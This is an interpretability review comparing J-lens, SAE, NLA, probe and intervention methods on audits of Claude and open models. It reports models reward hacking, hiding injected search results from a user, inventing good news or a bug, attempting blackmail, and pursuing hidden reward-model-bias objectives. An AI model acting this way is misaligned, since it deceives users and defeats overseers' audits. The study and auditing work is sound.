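The prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" shows both what the lens finds and what it misses. The model has to calculate 21, then 42, then 49. Gurnee and colleagues built an attribution graph for this prompt on Sonnet 4.5, using J-lens vectors as the nodes instead of transcoder latents. This method needs no trained dictionary, and every node already has a name. At each layer and token, a remainder node holds the part of the activation that the chosen vectors don't explain.

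All three results appeared as named nodes, in the right order. The node for 42 received influence from 21 and from a node named "doubled". The model had apparently combined "multiply" and "2" into one operation, and 2 had no node of its own. The first addition was mostly hidden. The node for 21 received some influence from "seventeen" and a remainder node, but none from 4.

The graph only suggests how the calculation works, so the researchers tested it by swapping concepts.

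| Swap | Answer if the model uses the concept | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the top answer |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| "Doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 7 → another number | 42 plus that number | Became more likely, but 49 stayed on top |
| 4 or 17 → another number | A different first sum | Almost no effect |

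The first two rows are the best evidence. Both swaps insert 63, but the answers differ because different steps remain. If the J-lens vector for 63 only pushed the model towards saying a particular number, both swaps should have given the same answer.

A separate test on Claude Opus 4.5 didn't use the lens to make the change. To replace 21 with another value $v$, the researchers averaged activations over many prompts with each value and added the difference at a single layer:

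$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \mu_v - \mu_{21}$$

This changed the answer at about 71% of the model's depth and had no effect earlier or later. The equivalent change to 42 worked at about 79%, and the change to 49 worked only in the last few layers. Each change worked at about the depth where the lens had first shown the number clearly. However, the two sets of tests come from different models, and only the second kind of evidence supports 49.

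The graph is much less reliable as a complete account. Most of the influence on the output ran through the unnamed remainders, and the graph was markedly less complete than graphs built from sparse dictionaries. The number 7 never appeared as a node, although the swap shows that the J-space partly represents it. "Seventeen" did appear, but swapping it had almost no effect. The connection from "doubled" to 42 looked fairly weak, yet swapping "doubled" changed the answer. The researchers also grouped "twent", 26 and 29 under the node for 21, because the decomposition can select a close but wrong token while the model is still working out a number. A reader who didn't know the calculation might not have grouped them this way.

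### When a longer list helps

Extending a ranked list often raises coverage and lowers precision, but these results don't show that every method must trade one for the other. Suppose ten concepts drove a decision and the top five items include four of them, so precision is 80% and coverage is 40%. If the next 15 items include three more, coverage rises to 70% and precision falls to 35%.

But the fall in precision depends on a good ranking. If the first five items included only one of the ten concepts and the next 15 included six, precision would rise from 20% to 35% and coverage from 10% to 70%. Falling precision is therefore partly a sign that the method put its best items first. If precision rises, the ranking needs attention before anyone chooses the list's length.

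Longer lists of active latents add useful items in some attribution graphs. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, JumpReLU transcoders had the worst reconstruction of the four designs but the second-highest replacement score. The paper attributes this score to the extra paths provided by their 452 active latents per token. The score is evidence about coverage, but it doesn't show whether the additional latents are named accurately.

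In a decomposition into J-lens vectors, each of the first 25 or so vectors improves the reconstruction more than a random direction would. Further vectors still explain more variance, but no more than random directions could. The number of useful vectors varies between texts, so a fixed list of 25 will be too long for some and too short for others.

An SAE that allows too many active latents can even learn a worse dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test on synthetic data with 128 known features, where a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents per input but only 23.4% with 50. Allowing more active latents during training changes what every latent represents, so it can lose correct features that would remain if items were only added to a finished list. With spare latents, an SAE can rebuild an activation from mixtures of features, so training puts less pressure on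 it to keep them separate. The number of active latents in a real model's SAE may therefore affect the quality of the concepts as well as how many a reader sees.

A better method can improve coverage without using more active latents. The best design in *Cross-Layer TopK* had 360 active latents, 20% fewer than the JumpReLU version, and scored higher on completeness and replacement. It also beat a per-layer version with the same 360 latents, by 0.04 on replacement and 0.008 on completeness. *Cross-Layer TopK* attributes these gains to better reconstruction.

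The J-lens has better coverage and precision than the logit lens, at least on Claude. There it found more of the known intermediates with lists of the same length, and its directions had a stronger effect on the output. A fair comparison of two methods should therefore use lists of the same length, or measure both coverage and precision over a range of lengths.

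## Using the methods on the same case

In the most direct comparison so far, one AI investigator used different tools for the same task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 six transcripts it had produced earlier and asked it to judge whether 18 claims about what the model had represented while producing them were true. At any token, the investigator could query a tool that returned top words from the Jacobian lens (J-lens), sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents, or a description from a natural-language autoencoder (NLA).

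### How a natural-language autoencoder works

An NLA describes an activation in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error

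$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2$$

where $h$ is the activation rescaled to length 1, $z$ is the verbalizer's text and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of sampled words. For the question about the animal that spins webs, the verbalizer might write one description that mentions spiders and another that mentions furniture. If the reconstructor approximates the activation more closely when given the spider description, training makes similar descriptions more likely.

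A fresh copy of the model produces nonsense when an activation is inserted into its prompt, so both copies need initial training before reinforcement learning. They were trained on guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 generated about what a language model would be processing at the end of various text snippets. After this training, the copies explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%.

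The loss does not reward true descriptions, and NLAs often invent details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred at nearby tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for repeated themes in the descriptions. They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

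### The scores on 18 claims

A judge model scored each claim out of ten, with half the points for the correct answer and half for the quality of the evidence. Gurnee and colleagues averaged ten runs for each claim. The J-lens tool returned the top 25 words at a single layer, 71% of the way through the model, because the NLA used that layer too. The investigator's instructions were to treat the words as a "bag of ideas" and look for themes.

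| Transcript | Claims | What Opus 4.6 did | J-lens compared with NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | 1 | Declined to blackmail an executive, without mentioning a test | About equal |
| Poetry | 4 | Rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit" | About equal |
| Misreported tool result | 4 | Answered 491, correctly, when a rigged calculator returned 492 | About equal |
| Answer thrashing | 3 | Worked out 24 again and again, then answered 48 | About equal |
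| Language switching | 3 | Answered an English message in Russian | 6.0 against 9.9 |
| Reward hacking | 3 | Gave 42 when asked for an odd number, after seeing that even numbers earned a reward | 4.5 against 10.0 |

The J-lens did well for a tool that takes so little work to build. It was slightly ahead in the four cases marked equal. It also did modestly better than the SAE on four claims and worse on one.

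The two shortfalls have different causes. One reward-hacking claim concerned whether the model registered that its answer had achieved a hidden goal, and whether it suspected an evaluation. The J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator called suggestive but far from conclusive. That was a fair reading, because the claim was about how several ideas related to one another, and a list of separate words can't express those relations.

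In the language case, one claim was that the model represented the user as Russian before the first Russian cue in the message, the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian-specific words at those early tokens, so the investigator judged the claim false. The J-lens appears to have missed the concept entirely, at least at the one layer it could read.

### Right answers taken from one of the tools

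The answer key came from the NLA paper, whose researchers had formed many of their conclusions by reading NLA descriptions. The NLA's scores of 9.9 and 10.0 therefore partly measure whether a second reader of such descriptions agrees with the first. The benchmark also gives no credit for findings that only the J-lens or the SAE could reveal, because the answer key contains no claims about them.

Some of the answers have independent support. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They later found training examples in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The model had apparently learned to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues, so the J-lens probably missed something real. For the rigged calculator, an attribution graph showed that latents for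 "ends with 91" were active before the tool returned anything.

The support for the reward-hacking answer is weaker. The researchers edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, converted both versions back to activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, which suggests that the representation of reward influenced its choice. But the experiment didn't test whether the model suspected it was being evaluated, which was part of the claim on which the J-lens lost points. The behaviour was also fragile and didn't recur through Anthropic's public interface.

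Evidence on NLAs in general is mixed. In the Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers replaced the warm-start guesses for Qwen2.5-7B with implausible ones. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee a true description, although the post's NLAs were fairly robust to milder faults in the guesses.

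*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that NLAs do read the activation. The experiment used models that had been separately trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Every model got the same prompts, which contained none of the secret words. At tokens in those prompts, the NLA named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. An NLA that only guessed from the surrounding text could not have told the models apart.

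Relevance propagation wasn't part of the 18-claim test, and no published study appears to compare it with the other tools on the same transcripts. Existing work combines it with those tools. Šula, for example, uses SAE latents to sharpen heatmaps of chest X-rays. A fair comparison would need different claims, because the investigator in the test had to say what the model represented at a token, while a heatmap shows which inputs mattered.

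### Other tests on shared cases

Investigators usually have no list of claims to check, which makes their task harder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this situation on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. It had been trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An investigator succeeded by discovering that the model had learned that these were documented biases, which was a single explanation for all its odd behaviors.

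Investigators with an NLA could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any configuration. They revealed individual habits, such as a latent for chocolate in recipes, but no latent for reward-model bias. The SAEs' training text probably mattered, since investigators in earlier work had succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model. An NLA trained at a later layer also fell short, describing specific biases but never mentioning reward models.

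Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a model with the same kind of hidden objective. The lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers included "reward" and "bias", even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" The J-lens didn't show either word in a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens didn't show them in the model that had it. But the researchers knew which words to count, and they didn't test whether an investigator would have noticed them.

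*Would this change your answer?* (2026) judged explanations by counterfactual experiments, which change the input to test whether the stated reason mattered. Agents used an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE's figures stayed within 0.005 of zero regardless of the number of queries or tokens per query, which suggests that it gave the agents almost no help.

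The J-lens score for a concept depends heavily on the words researchers choose for it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* compared how well several tools predicted when a model would write a marker associated with being tested. Across four benchmarks, a J-lens score with a long word list had a median AUC of 0.717, compared with 0.531 for Gurnee and colleagues' two-word score. On ordinary user requests, the long list reached 0.821 and an activation oracle reached 0.562, but the long list was close to chance on one of the other benchmarks.

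### Correcting the name of a latent

One method can also be used to correct an interpretation based on another. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the direction of an SAE latent and found "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" among the top words. The latent's most strongly activating contexts were passages about neutron capture in bismuth, a graph-algorithms conference in Tallinn and a measurement of the Hubble constant. These would usually have led to a label like "technical prose", but the passages turned out to include hoax and April Fools' papers. The latent was also active on the blackmail test, peaking on the artificial-looking parts of the emails.

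When they then suppressed the latent during the blackmail test, the number of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 28 to 10 out of 50. A name such as "technical prose" gives no reason to expect this drop, so the result favours the J-lens's name for the latent.

It would be stronger with a control. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that suppressing random SAE latents also reduced mentions of being tested in the model's output, though by less than suppressing latents related to evaluation. Suppressing a direction that promotes the word "fake" could also stop the model from calling a scenario fake in its output without changing whether it internally represents the scenario as fake, and this simpler explanation should be ruled out.

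This kind of correction works only for some latents. For a latent that tracked the loop variable in a piece of code, the J-lens words had nothing to do with its meaning. Gurnee and colleagues tested how sharply each latent's direction pointed to a few words. At the best layer, only about 15% of latents passed, not counting those that simply trigger the next word. For the rest, the contexts are still the better guide to meaning.

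### A working order for an investigation

A transcript from an audit of Claude Opus 4.5 shows how the methods could be used together. An auditing agent invited the model to search for anything it was curious about, and the model looked up interpretability research. The auditor returned invented search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. According to the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), the auditor had told the model that the user wouldn't see the search results. The model didn't mention these results to the user and instead described interpretability progress that it had made up.

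Someone investigating why the model left the results out could take the following five steps. Gurnee and colleagues describe only the first step for this transcript, and the other four are suggestions.

1. **Form hypotheses with a token readout (done).** Inside the false search results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". This suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection. When the user asked whether it had seen the results, the words changed to "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure".
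2. **Widen the search with SAE latents (suggested).** Run the same conversation with harmless search results and list the latents that differ. Latents for secrecy or for protecting a company's reputation would point to another motive, which may have no single-word name. Check each latent's contexts and its J-lens words before trusting its label.
3. **Find the responsible input with relevance propagation (suggested).** Start from the J-lens score for "injection" and propagate it back to the prompt. High relevance on the accusations would mean that the content made the model suspicious, while high relevance on the layout would point to the format.
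4. **Count cases with a probe (suggested).** Train it on genuine and false search results about the same subjects, then run it on many transcripts to see how often the model has this suspicion.
5. **Confirm with an intervention (suggested).** Suppress the directions for "fake" and "injection" and see whether the model now tells the user about the disbanded team.

The steps move from open questions to narrow ones. A probe requires a concept to look for, and an intervention requires a prediction, so neither is a good place to start when nobody knows what happened. An investigator who already has a specific suspicion can reasonably skip to step 4 or 5.

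Step 3 takes some care because an omission has no token. To explain the output itself, the researcher would need a contrast, such as the logit for the first word of the invented good news minus the logit for the first word of an honest report. For step 4, the evidence again favours a plain probe on the raw activations. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), such probes were 81.0% accurate at predicting whether Gemma 3 27B needed to use a tool, compared with 71.4% for probes on SAE latents.

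Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model recognised an injection and left the results out because of it. The J-lens words support the claim that it recognised an injection, and step 5 would test whether this caused the omission. The model could have suspected the results and still left them out for another reason, such as believing that the user would never see them. Suspicion also doesn't explain why it invented good news. A simple extra test is to tell the model that the user can see everything and check whether it still leaves the results out.

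In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda calls the J-lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses and less useful for validating them. The injection case impressed Nanda because the hypothesis wasn't obvious from reading the transcript. But Nanda expects many false positives and would treat an interesting readout as some evidence, well short of proof. Agreement between the J-lens and NLAs helps, but less than it would if the two tools were independent. As Nanda notes, both rely on how a model's internal directions relate to words, so they could miss the same things.

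Interventions can also mislead. In the blackmail test, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. Blackmail may have increased because the model no longer recognised the test, but Nanda points out that a model that can't write "this is a test" also loses the influence of that sentence on its later reasoning. A researcher could separate the two explanations by banning the same words from the output, leaving the activations alone and comparing the blackmail rates.

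### Which tokens to read

An investigator also has to decide where in a transcript to look. Applying a J-lens to every token takes little computing power, but at 25 layers and 25 words per layer, a 1,000-token transcript produces 625,000 words. Nanda suggests giving the top ten words at each token to a language model and asking it what stands out. With an NLA, computing power is the limit, because each description is about 500 tokens long and covering 10,000 tokens means generating about 5 million.

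In September 2026, Torrielli and colleagues studied which tokens to describe, using the NLAs available for four open models. They generated descriptions at all 4.7 million tokens in the transcripts, and a judge model classified each description by whether it was about the threat an auditor was looking for. They then tested ways of picking tokens in advance. They compared thirteen signals from the model's computation, such as how uncertain it was about the next token or how much its activation had changed, with a simple ranker that used only a token's place in the chat, such as whether it belonged to the user's message, the reply or the markers between them.

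The simple ranker beat the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows how often an audit found a relevant description after reading 5% of the tokens, as a share of how often it found one after reading all of them.

| Dataset | Ranker | Random tokens | Ranker, if three descriptions must be relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection (planted instructions) | 99.5% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
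| Taboo models (secret words) | 95.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Tensor Trust (attempts to hijack a model) | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Liars' Bench (lies by the model) | 81.3% | – | – |

The Tensor Trust row isn't very informative, because 68% to 86% of all its descriptions counted as relevant, including those from models that nobody was attacking. The last column matters more because NLA descriptions are most trustworthy when a claim recurs, and finding three relevant descriptions takes a larger budget than finding one. The judge also checked only whether a description was about the threat, not whether it was true.

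The transcripts were short, with median lengths of 74 to 264 tokens, so 5% meant roughly 4 to 13 tokens. The ranker also needed labelled descriptions from similar transcripts for training, which an auditor facing a new kind of threat won't have. A sensible default would be to read the suspicious passage and the markers just before the reply. Descriptions inside planted instructions were 13 to 66 times as likely to be relevant as those elsewhere. In the study of evaluation awareness, the J-lens and probes gave their best results at the marker that opens the model's turn.

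Such a default can miss a decision in the middle of a long reply. During an audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in code and decided to invent one, and the J-lens showed "panic" at the comma where it changed course. A ranker that uses only the structure of the chat would select that comma only by chance. Random sampling can also miss the relevant tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript and found fewer signs of evaluation awareness than the model had openly written down, because the relevant passage was a small part of a long response.

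*AuditBench* (2026) uses another filter for the logit lens, keeping only the tokens where the lens's prediction at a middle layer differs greatly from the model's final prediction. This removes tokens where the lens would only repeat the output, though some of the remaining tokens may be noise.

### What each method costs

| Method | Computing cost | Data needed | Access needed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
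| J-lens | Hours or less to fit, then one matrix multiplication per layer | 10 to 25 short texts | Activations and gradients | Ranked words at each token |
| SAE | A large training run, plus the cost of naming latents | Millions to billions of activations | Activations | Long list of named latents |
| Relevance propagation | One forward and one backward pass per score, with high memory use | None | Activations, gradients and rules for the architecture | Heatmap over the input |
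| Trained probe | Very little | Labelled examples with and without the concept | Activations | One score per token |
| NLA | Training two copies of the model, then hundreds of generated tokens per activation | Unlabelled text and another model's guesses about it | Weights and activations | A few paragraphs per token |
| Intervention | New runs for each change and its controls | A prediction, and often a matched prompt | Ability to edit activations | Change in the model's behaviour |

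The difference in compute between fitting a J-lens and training an NLA is especially large. For Gemma 3 27B, the NLA's reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 high-end graphics processors, or 576 processor-hours. Nanda's team fitted a J-lens to a 397-billion-parameter model in about 8 processor-hours. The processors differed slightly and the team used only four texts, but the J-lens still took about one-seventieth of the processor time on a model nearly 15 times the size.

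For some open models, other people have already done the training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their open-model NLAs, and Neuronpedia hosts fitted J-lenses. Someone who can only chat with a closed model can't use any of these methods on it directly. They can run its transcripts through an open model instead, and Obeso and colleagues found that a probe for made-up names works nearly as well that way. But the readout then reflects how the open model processes the text, which may differ from what the closed model represented while writing it.
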